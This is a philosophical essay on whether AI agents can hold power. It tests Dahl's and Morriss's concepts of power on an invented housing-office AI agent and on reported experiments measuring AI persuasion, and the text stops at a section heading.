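# Can AI agents hold power? Intentions, interests and answerability in rival concepts of power

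## What the question asks

Political theorists have never agreed on a definition of power. In three of the best-known accounts, the political scientist Robert Dahl defined it as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, the political philosopher Peter Morriss treats it as an ability, and the political and social theorist Steven Lukes ties it to the interests of the people it affects. Nearly every candidate they considered for holding power was a person or a group of people, such as a government, firm or union, so they could leave it vague what sort of thing can hold power. That vagueness is a bigger problem now that software handles claims, payments and complaints. If a city uses a program to sort its poorest residents' applications, the three accounts may disagree about whether the program holds some power over those residents or only the people behind it do.

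A theorist who reserves power for certain kinds of holder can require at least three different things of them. The first is intentions, meaning that the holder acts in order to bring about an outcome. The second is interests of its own, so that what it does can leave it better or worse off. The third is answerability, meaning that others can ask the holder for reasons for its conduct, and that it can give them and change in response. Ordinary adults have all three, so it is easy to switch from one requirement to another without noticing.

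Intentions, interests and answerability do not always occur together. A sleepwalker who shoves her brother down the stairs has interests, and at breakfast she can answer questions and agree to lock her door at night, but she did not intend the shove. A corporation plans to close a factory, closes it, and explains itself to courts and regulators through its representatives. It is much less clear whether the corporation has interests of its own, since perhaps things are good or bad for it only through being good or bad for its owners, staff and customers. A two-year-old queen who wants to keep her nurse screams until the court gives way. She clearly has interests and acts to get what she wants, but she cannot give reasons when asked.

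If these descriptions are right, none of the three features guarantees either of the others. The corporation is the weakest case, because someone who thinks that whatever furthers a thing's aims is thereby good for it will say that the corporation has interests, and that anything with intentions does too. The sleepwalker is open to a different doubt. She had no intention that night but could still form intentions in general, so it matters whether the requirement of intention applies to the person who has the power or to the occasion of its use.

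### Having power and using it

Holding power means having a capacity, and exercising power means using that capacity. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, describes two ways of missing this distinction, both taken from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. The first reduces a power to its exercise, as political scientists do when they count who wins disputes and call the winners powerful. The second reduces it to its vehicle, the wealth or weapons used to exercise it. Lukes observes that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and discovered that this was not the same as power.

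Holding power does not require wanting it, either. The political theorist Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, recalls that John Stuart Mill deplored the authority Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill could decline to use this authority, but he could not get rid of it unless the law changed. If power were defined as requiring an intention to dominate, Mill would have had no power over his wife, though her legal position would have been just as bad. So even if nobody exercises power without intending something, a person who merely could form the intention may still hold power.

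The other distinction is between power to and power over. Power to is the ability to bring about an outcome, whether or not other people are involved. Power over is a relation in which one party can affect the conduct, options or interests of another. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013) quotes the view that a man may have power to accomplish something by himself, and that this power "is not relational at all". Lukes treats power over as one kind of power to, namely the ability to have other people in your power. He finds the same distinction in Spinoza's Latin, where *potentia* is the power of things in nature, including people, to exist and act, and *potestas* means having someone in your power.

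Power over others can be benign. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their good. Even then, power over others involves a second party with interests of its own. So when a theorist says that power has to do with interests, the claim may concern the interests of the party that holds the power or those of the party subject to it. Only a claim about the holder's interests would set a condition that the holder has to meet.

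### Why fire and whisky have power

In its most general sense, power requires no intentions, interests or answerability. John Locke, in *Of Power*, a chapter of his seventeenth-century *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, describes power as being "able to make, or able to receive any change". He calls the first active power, such as fire's power to melt gold, and the second passive power, such as gold's power to be melted. Fire meets this definition although it wants nothing, gains nothing and cannot explain what it does. Lukes extends the definition to include the ability to resist change, which both a sea wall and a government that outlasts its opponents have.

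Locke wondered whether matter might lack active power altogether. He observed that a billiard ball struck by a cue only passes on the motion it has received, and he thought we get the idea of beginning a motion from finding that we can move our bodies just by willing it. The modern thought that a machine only passes on the push its makers gave it closely resembles his point about the billiard ball. Locke's claim was about where people get their clearest idea of active power. He expressly declined to inquire into where power itself comes from, and he went on speaking of the active powers of natural substances "according to common apprehension". Reading the passage as an early argument that power requires a mind therefore goes further than he did.

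If political power requires a mind, that requirement must come from something other than the general meaning of the word "power". Several recent writers supply it by narrowing the subject. Abizadeh sets aside the causal powers that any entity might have and considers only the power of intentional agents, which he takes to be centrally the capacity to obtain what one might want. In his example, a man takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed by someone who sees it. The man helped to cause the robbery, but it would be strange to say that he exercised power in bringing it about. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, similarly separates what people can voluntarily determine from powers such as that of water to dissolve sugar, or of his own body to displace water if he accidentally falls into a pond. The sleepwalker's shove belongs in the second group because it is not voluntary.

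Abizadeh's wallet example shows that, on one notion of power, causing something is not enough. It cannot show that this is the only notion worth having, because he chose which notion to discuss before he chose the example. That choice needs a reason, and we could sensibly look for one in what people want the concept for.

### Three purposes

Lukes reports finding only one author, Morriss, who had asked what we need the concept of power for. Morriss answers that people talk about power in three contexts, which he calls practical, moral and evaluative.

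The practical purpose is to know who can affect us, so that we can get their help or avoid being harmed by them. Morriss cites a remark by the political theorist Brian Barry that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. A bribe works only on someone who wants something, so the remark picks out only holders of power who have wants. But to avoid harm, we also need to know about things that want nothing, as a sailor needs to know what a storm can do even though it has no plans. Knowing a holder's intentions often helps in predicting what it will do, which makes intentions useful evidence but doesn't make them a condition of having power.

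The moral purpose is to decide whom to hold responsible. On Morriss's account, power matters here chiefly because people who lacked it can be excused. An alibi shows that the accused could not have committed the crime, and a bystander may be excused for a disaster if she shows that she could not have prevented it. Lukes thinks power and responsibility are more closely connected than this. Answerability seems most relevant in this context, because there is little point in demanding reasons from something that cannot understand the demand.

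The evaluative purpose is to judge a society by the power people have in it. Morriss distinguishes whether citizens have the power to meet their own needs and wants from whether they are free from the power of others. A society can fail the first standard without anyone in particular dominating anyone else. Lukes gives the example of a large city's housing market, where many people cannot get decent homes they can afford, partly because renters, lenders, developers and planners each pursue their own ends without coordination. For Morriss that is enough to condemn the arrangements, even if no one intended or foresaw the harm. Lukes objects that the two standards are less separate in practice, because landlords who discriminate and corrupt officials keep some people out deliberately, and politicians who could remedy the rest but do not are powerful too. He still agrees with Morriss that the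 complaint can be valid even if nobody intended the harm.

A requirement can therefore be sound for one purpose and mistaken for another. It may be right to insist that a holder of power can answer for what it did if the aim is to find someone to blame. But the same requirement would make us overlook real dangers if we wanted to know what might cut off a family's rent money. Gilabert likewise allows that different accounts of power may suit different roles.

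Morriss thinks some of these disagreements are only about purposes. A utilitarian who celebrates people's power to satisfy their wants is not contradicting a romantic who laments their lack of power for self-development. Lukes replies, in effect, that many disputes remain. People can agree on the facts and still disagree about where power lies, because they disagree morally and politically about what deserves attention. Anyone defending a requirement therefore has to name a purpose and also argue that the purpose needs it.

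### An AI agent in a housing office

In late 2026 an AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text), that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a database or an email account, without a person approving each step. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, describe agency as a bundle of capacities that come in degrees. A system may represent its surroundings, direct itself at goals, attach expected values to its options, choose among them, plan, and learn from what happens, all with varying independence. Even a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room is a modest agent on this scale. Current AI agents rank higher, but people still set most of their final goals, and the systems mainly choose the intermediate steps. Calling these systems agents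 should not settle any question about power in advance, because the name comes from a usage as loose as Chai and Railton's, whereas Abizadeh reserves "agent" for beings that act on intentions.

An AI agent's designers are the people who train it, set its objectives or write its standing instructions. Its deployer is the organisation that uses it on other people.

This report tests the rival concepts on an invented case. A city housing office gives rent support to tenants who have fallen behind and uses a company's AI agent to handle the applications. The company's staff, who trained the agent and wrote its standing instructions, are the designers, and the housing office is the deployer. The agent reads each application and recommends a settlement that specifies how much of the debt the city should pay and on what terms. It decides which cases reach a human official and which go through on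 its recommendation alone. It also answers applicants' questions about what they can claim and what will happen next. Its account on the office's computer system has permissions to suspend payments and close files. The agent has never used these permissions, and nobody at the office has thought to remove them.

Those permissions are the clearest example of something the agent might hold without using. The agent controls which cases an official sees every day, and if it has power over anyone, it has power over the tenants whose files never leave the queue. Much of the rest is power to do things, such as reading a thousand applications in an afternoon, which would count as an ability even if it left no tenant better or worse off.

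People will ask different questions about this office depending on their purpose. A tenant who is two months behind on her rent wants to know what could stop her getting the money, and that includes the agent whether or not it has a mind. If she loses her home because her file never reached an official, a tribunal will want somebody who can give reasons for that and put it right. A councillor reviewing the scheme may ask whether tenants in the city can now get help when they need it, and how far they depend on decisions they cannot contest, regardless of what happened to her file or who was to blame.

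## Dahl: power as a change in someone else's behaviour

Robert Dahl's definition of power depends only on what people do and what they would have done otherwise. It suits the tenant who wants to know what could stop her rent money, because she is worried about effects on her life, whatever those who cause them may be thinking.

Dahl's 1957 paper *The Concept of Power* starts with two traffic examples. In the first, a man on a street corner tells himself that he commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they all do. Most people would think him mentally ill if he insisted that he had made them do it. In the second, a policeman at a junction where most cars go straight ahead orders drivers to turn, and they turn. Only the policeman changes what drivers do, because they would have kept right without the man's command. Dahl takes A's power over B to be the extent to which A "can get B to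 do something that B would not otherwise do".

The man on the corner has everything a theorist might require of a power-holder's mind. He intends the drivers to keep right, is safer if they do, and could explain himself to anyone who asked. None of this gives him power over the drivers, so on Dahl's account no mental feature is enough for power, though one might still be necessary.

### Base, means, scope and amount

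Dahl thinks that saying only that A has power over B tells us very little. A useful statement also gives the base, means, scope and amount of the power. The base is whatever A can draw on to affect B. For an American president dealing with a senator, it might include jobs to hand out, the veto and personal charm. The base has no effect until A uses it, and the means are the ways A does this, such as promising a judgeship. The scope is the set of B's responses that A can affect, such as passing a bill. The amount is how much A's act changes the probability of such a response.

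In the housing office, the agent's base includes its place in the procedure, the files it can read and the applicants' belief that the office will follow its recommendations. Its means is the recommendation, and the scope is the applicant's decision to accept a settlement. Other people gave the agent its entire base, but that is no reason to deny that it has power. The uniform and the law that the policeman relies on at the junction also came from other people, and he would have little success without them.

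### The measure M

Dahl calls the amount of power M, after *Macht*, the German word for power. If w is something A might do and x is a response B might make, then

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w) = p1 − p2

Dahl gives the example of a student called Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays the same, p1 and p2 are both 0.01, and M is 0. Suppose Dahl then threatens to fail him in the course unless he reads the book, and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. M is now 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Dahl wants the same thing both times, but only the threat gives him power over Jones's holiday reading.

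Dahl sets three necessary conditions for a relation of power. A's act must come before B's response, so a company president who only announces what his head of sales has already proposed may not be the one in charge. A and B must be connected in some way, though Dahl deliberately leaves "connection" undefined. The act must also change the probability that B does x, so p1 and p2 cannot be equal. M reaches its maximum of 1 when B always does x after A acts and never does it otherwise.

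Suppose applicants accept a settlement 60% of the time if the agent recommends it, and 25% of the time if the office sends the same offer without a recommendation. Then M = 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the recommendation adds about thirty-five acceptances per hundred applicants. This is a net figure, because the recommendation could win over forty people and put off five. The agent's power over a particular applicant may therefore be well above 0.35, or below zero.

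The 25% also has to be the rate at which these same applicants would have accepted without the recommendation, which is hard to observe. Dahl met this difficulty when he and two colleagues used recorded votes from 1946 to 1954 to rank 34 US senators by influence. A senator who influenced nobody, but always guessed how the majority would vote and voted with it, would have ranked at the top. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. The same problem could arise with the housing agent if it recommends settlements mainly to applicants whose files suggest that they will accept anything. Most of them will then accept, even if the recommendation makes no difference. The office could test for this by withholding the recommendation from a random half of the applicants and comparing the acceptance rates of the two halves.

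### Negative power and the holder's intent

M can fall below zero. Dahl imagines that whenever he asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, the boy goes swimming, though he would have stayed at home if Dahl had said nothing. If x is staying at home, p1 is 0 and p2 is 1, so M is −1. Dahl calls this negative power and admits that people do not ordinarily think of it as power. The housing agent would have negative power if tenants distrusted software so much that a recommendation cut acceptances from 25% to 10%, making M −0.15.

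The father does not intend his son to go swimming, yet M is as negative as it can be. Dahl concludes that negative power and M are both "independent of the intent of A". A researcher still has to decide which response counts as positive, and may base that choice on A's aims or on something else. In Dahl's example, x is Congress defeating a bill and w is the president including the bill in his programme, so M is positive if the president's backing makes a bill more likely to fail.

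Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, points out that a person who knows he has negative power can exploit it. The father could keep his son at home by telling him to go swimming. Doing this would take an intention and some insight into the boy, but the boy's contrariness, and so the negative M, existed before his father noticed it.

Riker, a political scientist, compared Dahl's definition with four rival formulas, which help check whether Dahl left out something about the holder that others thought essential. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by counting how often, across every possible order in which members could join a side, that voter would turn it from losing to winning. James March measured how far someone's choice narrows the range of outcomes. Dorwin Cartwright took the strongest act available to A and subtracted the force with which B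 would resist it from the force with which B would comply. Georg Karlsson measured the gap between the best and worst results that A could bring about for B, as B values them.

These formulas can give different results. If three people have equal chances of settling an outcome and no way of influencing one another, Shapley and Shubik's formula gives each of them a third of the power, while Dahl's gives none of them any. Riker calls Shapley and Shubik's kind of power ego-oriented, because its object is to increase what A gets, and Dahl's other-oriented.

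Under Shapley and Shubik's formula, ego-oriented power does not require a holder with interests of its own, because the formula contains only votes. Riker gives the example of a body whose members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and decide by simple majority. The member with 50 votes has two thirds of the power and the other two have a sixth each. A program that cast the single vote by a fixed rule would also have a sixth, whether or not it benefited from winning. Riker can derive the same figures from a more general formula by assuming that casting the deciding vote is worth 1 to a member and anything else is worth 0, but he stipulates these values and they need not correspond to any benefit. Karlsson's formula does depend on interests, but on B's rather than the power holder's.

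Riker also thinks that Dahl's kind of power rests on the popular idea of a cause as a recipe, although Dahl had tried to avoid the topic of causation. On this idea, heat causes iron to glow because anyone who wants glowing iron can get it by heating some. Only the person following the recipe needs a purpose, and that person need not be part of the cause. The housing office can follow the recipe "more tenants accept if the agent recommends it", and it works whether or not the agent has aims.

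### Does "get" imply a purpose?

Lukes complained in 2015 that Dahl's 1957 concept of power was so broad that it included accidental influence. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin answers that the key word in Dahl's definition is "get", which he takes to imply intention. Someone who asks a friend to get a congressman to support a smoking ban wants the friend to bring about that support on purpose, and a parent who tells his son to get a haircut also has a deliberate act in mind.

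Some of Dahl's wording favours this reading. He says the intuitive idea of power seems to involve a "successful attempt" by A, and when he explains the time lag he refers to A's "power attempts". Both phrases imply that A has a purpose. His examples are also mostly commands, requests and threats.

The haircut example is weak evidence, because the son does the getting and the purpose comes from the sentence being an order. The relevant phrase is "get someone to do something", and its subject can be a thing with no purposes. For example, a woman may say that a shadow on an X-ray got her to give up smoking.

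A more careful version of Baldwin's reading would allow for negative power by requiring only that A attempt something, whether or not B's response matches it. The father who drives his son out of the house was at least trying to get the lawn mown. M would then depend on A having some intention, whatever it was. None of Dahl's examples clearly rules this out. But he says only that the idea of a successful attempt "hints at" his third condition, and his formal statement of that condition mentions only the two probabilities, not an attempt. His measure therefore applies to anything A might do or not do, including by accident.

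Baldwin also argues that many of Dahl's critics looked for his concept of power in *Who Governs?* (1961) when they should have looked in his 1957 paper. In the book, a study of the city of New Haven, Dahl judged people influential if they succeeded in starting or vetoing policy proposals. Baldwin notes that this was only one of the book's six working measures. The best-known early criticism of it, by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, was that it missed people's ability to keep issues off the agenda, but Baldwin points out that they never cite the 1957 paper. Anyone who takes that working measure for Dahl's definition will conclude that a holder of power must have proposals to push, which would rule out software like the housing agent, since it has never proposed a policy.

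Another of Baldwin's arguments counts against his reading of "get". He quotes the sociologist Marion Levy's warning that the more elements a definition contains, the more things it makes true by definition. Baldwin uses this to argue against including interests in the definition of power, and he cites Dahl's later remark that if we define the two separately, we can still say everything we want about how they are related. The same argument applies to purpose. If power required purpose by definition, nobody could discover that a party had great power over others and used it mostly without meaning to. It seems we'd want to be able to discover that, whether the party is a government or a program.

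### What experiments on AI persuasion measure

Dahl doubted that researchers could often collect the data M requires, since nobody can rerun a Senate vote with one senator silent. Researchers who study AI persuasion can collect such data more easily, because they can randomly assign who hears from a system.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments of this kind, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy, such as raising the state pension age, on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Some talked to an AI system trying to persuade them and others to a human trying to do the same, without knowing which. A control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political.

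The AI systems beat every group of humans. They moved average agreement 8.2 points further than 132 laypeople hired online, and 5.6 points further than 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with more than a thousand entrants. They also moved it 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, and still moved agreement 4.1 points less than the AI did.

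The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. In Dahl's terms, much of the base of the system's power is the speed at which it can produce facts.

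The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting each person give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 17 pence over the control group, and talking to an experienced charity canvasser raised it by about 6 pence.

These experiments meet Dahl's three conditions. The conversation comes before the response and connects the two parties, and the control group shows what people would have done without it. But M is a difference in the probability that someone does something, and the main results are shifts on a scale of agreement and average donations. If everyone in a group moves 13 points on the agreement scale, from 20 to 33, no opponent has become a supporter. The closest figure to M in the fourth experiment is the share of people who gave anything at all, which was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.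 It still isn't a value of M, because it compares two persuaders rather than an act with its absence.

In a follow-up survey in September 2026, the researchers also found that much of the change in attitudes had faded, for both AI and human persuaders, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. Anyone reporting a value of M should therefore say when the response was measured. A tenant persuaded to sign a binding settlement, however, would still be bound by it after the effect on her attitudes had faded.

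The methods that change attitudes most do not seem to be the ones that change conduct most. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, who could sign a real petition under their own names after talking to an AI. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, which gives values of M of about 0.13 and 0.20. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue, the approach behind the AI's success against the debaters, was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign. The effects on signing were concentrated among people who already supported the cause. M rightly includes these effects, because the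 AI got supporters to sign who would not otherwise have done so.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) comes closer still to the housing case. In its experiment, 2,012 readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were "sponsored". When the researchers told a chatbot to promote these titles, 61.2% of readers chose one. When the chatbot only listed them first, with neutral descriptions, 26.8% did, and on an ordinary search page that also favoured sponsored titles, 22.4% did. So M is 0.34 if the alternative is the neutral chatbot and 0.39 if it is the search page. Because the sponsored titles were random, the chatbot could not have done this well by guessing which books people already wanted, as a chameleon would. Only 22.3% of the readers it steered in this way, with no warning and no "Sponsored" labels,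 reported noticing any bias, but M does not depend on whether they noticed.

The two systems are not necessarily equally powerful just because the figure of 0.34 is close to the housing agent's invented 0.35. Dahl could almost always get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without deciding to treat the two groups and their responses as comparable. Few people would treat a free e-book as comparable to a household's rent debt.

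In all three studies the researchers told the AI systems what to promote, so the figures do not show whether the systems had any purpose of their own, but M can be calculated without knowing that.

### Storms, traffic lights and unused powers

If a city replaces Dahl's policeman with a traffic light, M could stay the same, because the light may make just as many drivers turn who would otherwise have gone straight ahead. A storm also keeps fishing boats in harbour that would otherwise have sailed. A definition that gives lights and weather power over people seems too broad.

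Dahl avoids this result by limiting power to relations among people. His actors may be offices, governments or whole nations, but all of them consist of humans. He concedes that ordinary speech also allows power relations with animals and objects, but he leaves these out because humans alone give him enough to study and because the social theory he has in mind is interesting only when it deals with humans. These reasons explain his choice of subject, but they do not show that his definition can apply only to humans. Once a program determines which tenants' files an official sees, political scientists have much the same reason to study the program as to study the official.

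Dahl's distinction between base and means gives a better reply about the traffic light. Drivers obey it because of the law and the police, so we can treat the light as a means by which the traffic authority uses its power. Someone could say the same of the housing agent. But nobody uses a storm as a means, and here it seems better to accept the result, since a sailor has to take account of storms as well as harbourmasters. The result would be troubling if M were enough for blame, but M has never been enough, even among people. A driver whose car stalls at a junction changes what a hundred others do, but they would be wrong to blame her for that alone.

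Anyone who says that the agent has power but the traffic light does not has to name a difference between them. One difference is that the agent reads each application and adjusts its recommendation to fit, while a simple light runs on a timer. But M would be the same if the agent chose its recommendations by lot and applicants responded in the same way, so the reason this difference matters has to come from outside Dahl's definition.

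Critics also object that M covers only power that somebody uses, and so wrongly reduces power to its exercise. The formula is less vulnerable to this objection than it looks, because p1 is the probability that B would do x if A did w, which can be high even if A never does w. The housing agent has never closed a file, but if closing a tenant's file would raise the chance that she goes to a moneylender from 10% to 70%, M is already 0.60. This figure is hard to establish, because there are no closures to count and the office would have to estimate it from similar cases. Dahl's formula also assumes that A can do w, without explaining what makes this true.

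The case is harder when people respond to an act that never comes. Suppose tenants hear that the agent can close incomplete files, so they hurry to send in their papers. The agent has closed no files and threatened nobody, so the response breaks Dahl's condition that the act come first. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this pattern the rule of anticipated reactions. Baldwin reports that Dahl, following a book by his student Jack Nagel, changed his definition in 1976 to cover it. In the new definition, A's preferences lead to the change in B's behaviour. Baldwin considers this the one fundamental revision Dahl made in the six editions of his textbook.

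The revision puts the cause back before the effect, because A's preference exists before B responds to it. It also requires something in A's mind for the first time. A preference is less than an intention, since a king whose courtiers wear blue because he likes it need not have planned anything. But anticipation probably does not always depend on a preference. People board up their windows before a hurricane without thinking it has any preference, and the tenants may simply have learned that incomplete files get closed.

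We can account for the tenants without appealing to preferences if we choose a different w. Let w be the office's decision to give the agent permission to close files, and compare what tenants do with and without that permission. The decision comes before the tenants respond, and M is easy to define. But the decision is the office's act, so this M measures the office's power. To credit the agent itself with power over the tenants who hurry, we have to say either that it has preferences or that merely holding a permission can count as its act.

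Dahl's 1957 definition places no mental requirements on the holder of power. The agent's recommendations reach the tenants before they decide and change what they do. That is enough for the agent to have power over them, unless we keep Dahl's restriction to people, which he adopted for reasons unrelated to minds. The 1976 version requires the holder to have preferences. Neither version requires the holder to intend the result, benefit from it or be able to answer for it. If it still seems absurd that a storm could have power over a fishing fleet in any sense that matters to politics, that may be a reason to require intention, but Dahl did not give that reason.

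## Morriss: power as an ability

Dahl's formula compares what B does if A acts with what B does if A doesn't, and it takes for granted that A can act. Peter Morriss thinks that power lies in this ability to act. In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987, reissued in 2002 with a long new introduction), he treats power as a disposition, a property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. Sugar is soluble even when it is dry, because it would dissolve if put in water. Likewise, a minister has the power to ban a drug even in years when she bans nothing.

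Morriss applies this idea strictly. In *Steven Lukes on the concept of power* (2006), he holds that Lukes could save his case by accepting that its central concept isn't power.

Morriss's definition of power as an ability is circular, but it still rules out reducing a power to its exercise or to its vehicle. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, objects that "can" already means "has the power to", so anyone who defines power as a capacity, an ability or a disposition is going in a circle. He credits Morriss with showing that power over people is one kind of power to do things, but he doesn't think that a string of near-synonyms amounts to a definition.

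### Whisky and its alcohol

Whisky has the power to intoxicate people even while it is still in the bottle. Someone who says that it has no such power until somebody drinks it commits what Morriss calls the exercise fallacy. Someone who says that the power is the alcohol commits the vehicle fallacy, because the alcohol gives whisky the power but is not the power itself. Kenny, whom Lukes quotes, finds the first fallacy in Hume, who thought it frivolous to distinguish a power from its exercise, and the second in Descartes, who tried to identify the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties.

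An inspector at the housing office could make either mistake about whether the agent can close files. If she finds no closed files in the log and reports that the agent can't close any, she has confused the power with its exercise. She has confused the power with its vehicle if she reports that the agent can close files because its account settings include the permission. The agent may still have no command for closing a file, or another program may block the command.

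In *Power, Capability and Ableness*, the political scientist Keith Dowding (2008) denies that the vehicle fallacy is always a fallacy. He argues that whisky's connection with alcohol is no accident. People developed alcoholic drinks for a purpose, partly because alcohol kills germs, and he calls alcohol's power to intoxicate "naturally necessary". If the alcohol gives whisky its power, then measuring the alcohol seems a good way to measure the power. Dowding says the same about social resources, provided we measure them relationally. How much power a thousand pounds gives its owner depends on how much money everyone else has.

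That proviso gives Morriss a reply. Dowding notes that people differ in how strongly alcohol affects them, so the alcohol content of a glass doesn't tell us what the glass will do to a particular drinker. We would have to add facts about the drinker or, in the case of money, about prices and rivals. Once we have added everything that affects the outcome, we have gone beyond measuring the vehicle and worked out what its owner can do with it, which is what Morriss meant by power. Dowding is still right that resources are often the best evidence available, and Lukes agrees that counting them can give a clue to who has power.

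### Ability and ableness

Morriss distinguishes two senses of "can". *Ability* is what someone can do in suitable conditions, and *ableness* is what they can do in their actual conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) illustrates a similar distinction with two trained tennis players. One stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, while the other has neither and is miles from a court. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the first is in a position to do it.

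To say that something has an ability, we have to know which conditions count as suitable. Dowding observes that when we call a glass fragile, we have in mind the temperatures at which people handle glasses. Politics has no equally settled standard. A junior minister may be able to block a bill when the prime minister is weak, but it is hard to say whether the prime minister's weakness is a normal condition or a lucky one.

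Lukes finds the word "ableness" artificial and speaks instead of context-bound and context-transcending ability. He adds that resistance affects the two differently. A landlord whose tenants never complain has as much context-bound ability to raise their rents today as he could have. His context-transcending ability depends on what opposition he could overcome in other circumstances, and it may be very small.

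Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, would drop the term "ableness" because she thinks ableness is simply what power is. That definition would suit the tenant who wants to know what could stop her rent money this month. It would be less suitable for the city when choosing between two software products, since the city needs to know what each could do in conditions that haven't arisen yet.

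Dowding's other complaint is that Morriss leaves out strategy. What a person can get depends on what others do, and they may act differently when they see what she is doing. Dowding concludes that strategic considerations belong to "the very essence" of the concept of power.

Ableness partly accounts for this point, because a person's actual conditions include other people and their likely responses. But it is easy to describe those conditions as if the holder's actions would not change them. Suppose the housing agent could close any one of a thousand files without attracting attention, but after the fortieth closure somebody at the office would notice and revoke the permission. The agent could close any given file but not all of them. A list of separate abilities would therefore exaggerate the agent's power unless it also showed which of them the agent could use together. Morriss's definition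 survives this objection, but applying it requires some of the analysis that Dowding asks for.

### Bringing about an outcome

Morriss also distinguishes effecting from affecting. To effect an outcome is to bring it about, whereas to affect something is only to make a difference to it. He connects power with effecting. A tourist who stops to photograph a religious procession may affect its route, as people move around her, but she can't make it go down any particular street. The housing agent's long, formal messages may affect tenants in many ways, irritating some and reassuring others, but the agent's power lies in the definite results it can produce, such as settling a claim or keeping a file away from an official.

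The verb "effect" sounds purposeful, so it matters whether Morriss thinks a holder of power must intend the outcome. He holds that we can condemn a society for harm nobody intended, but this does not show that he thinks power requires no intention. That claim is about how to judge a society, and it could be right even if individuals had power only over what they intend.

The idea of a disposition is a better guide. A power that someone holds for years can't depend on what she intends at a given moment. Lukes separates the ability to bring about what I actually intend from the ability to bring about what I might intend, and only the second could be a condition of holding power on Morriss's account. So the account doesn't require an actual intention, though it may still require a holder who could form one.

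The reason for such a requirement would be control. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that, in one sense, a person who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll one. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls this simple ability and contrasts it with intentional ability, which requires some control over the result. People who ask about power usually want to know about control. The CIA would waste its money bribing an official who could swing a vote only by a fluke. But in this argument, intention matters because it makes the result depend on what the holder selects. If software can produce the same dependence without intention, the argument gives no reason to exclude it.

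### How little agency is enough

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry does exclude mere objects from having abilities. It uses "power" for whatever objects and agents are capable of, and reserves "ability" for powers that relate an agent to an action. A glass has a disposition to break when struck, but it has no abilities. Not all of an agent's powers are abilities either. The power to speak French is an ability because speaking is an action, but the power to understand French is not, because understanding a sentence isn't normally something one does. If political power is an ability in this sense, the housing agent can hold it only if it counts as an agent.

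The entry concedes that "action" and "agent" are both vague. It also presents its restriction as a way to mark out a subject, so we can't use the restriction to prove that software lacks abilities. We need to ask what agency contributes.

The conditional analysis, a prominent theory, says that someone has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. In this theory, trying only selects one of the things she might do. A chess program lists the legal moves and selects one, and it would make any of those moves if it selected it. This suggests that having abilities requires only a set of options and a process that selects among them.

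This standard explains the difference between a storm and the housing agent, which Dahl's definition could not. A storm keeps boats in harbour, but it does not select between keeping them there and letting them sail. It has a disposition to sink boats but no ability to do so. The housing agent can do several things with a file, and what happens to the file depends on which one it selects.

This standard may be too weak, because a thermostat also meets it. A thermostat can switch the heating on or off, and it selects according to the temperature. Erasmus Mayr and Barbara Vetter's *Adaptive abilities* offers a stricter test. It argues that abilities differ from other powers in that agents exercise them adaptively. If a valve sticks, a thermostat goes on sending the same signal to a boiler that no longer responds. When a database rejects an AI agent's request, the agent can reword the request,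 look for the information elsewhere or write to an official. The housing agent therefore seems to meet this test better than the thermostat does. Even if a thermostat passed, few people would call it powerful. Morriss says that people are more powerful "the more important the results they can obtain are", and heating a corridor is not a very important result.

It is also unclear how abilities relate to dispositions. Vetter (2019), in *Are abilities dispositions?*, argues that two current views about which dispositions our abilities are both fail as general accounts. If she is right, calling power a disposition cannot fully explain it, in people or in machines. But her argument wouldn't show that power also requires a mind.

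The conditional analysis also credits some people with abilities they lack. A man with a severe phobia of spiders might easily pick one up if he tried, but be unable to bring himself to try. An AI agent whose training rules out a certain command may be similar. The command would work if the agent issued it, but perhaps nothing could lead the agent to do so. A system is able to take an option only if the process that selects its actions could select that option in some circumstances that might really occur.

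### Measuring abilities without a mind

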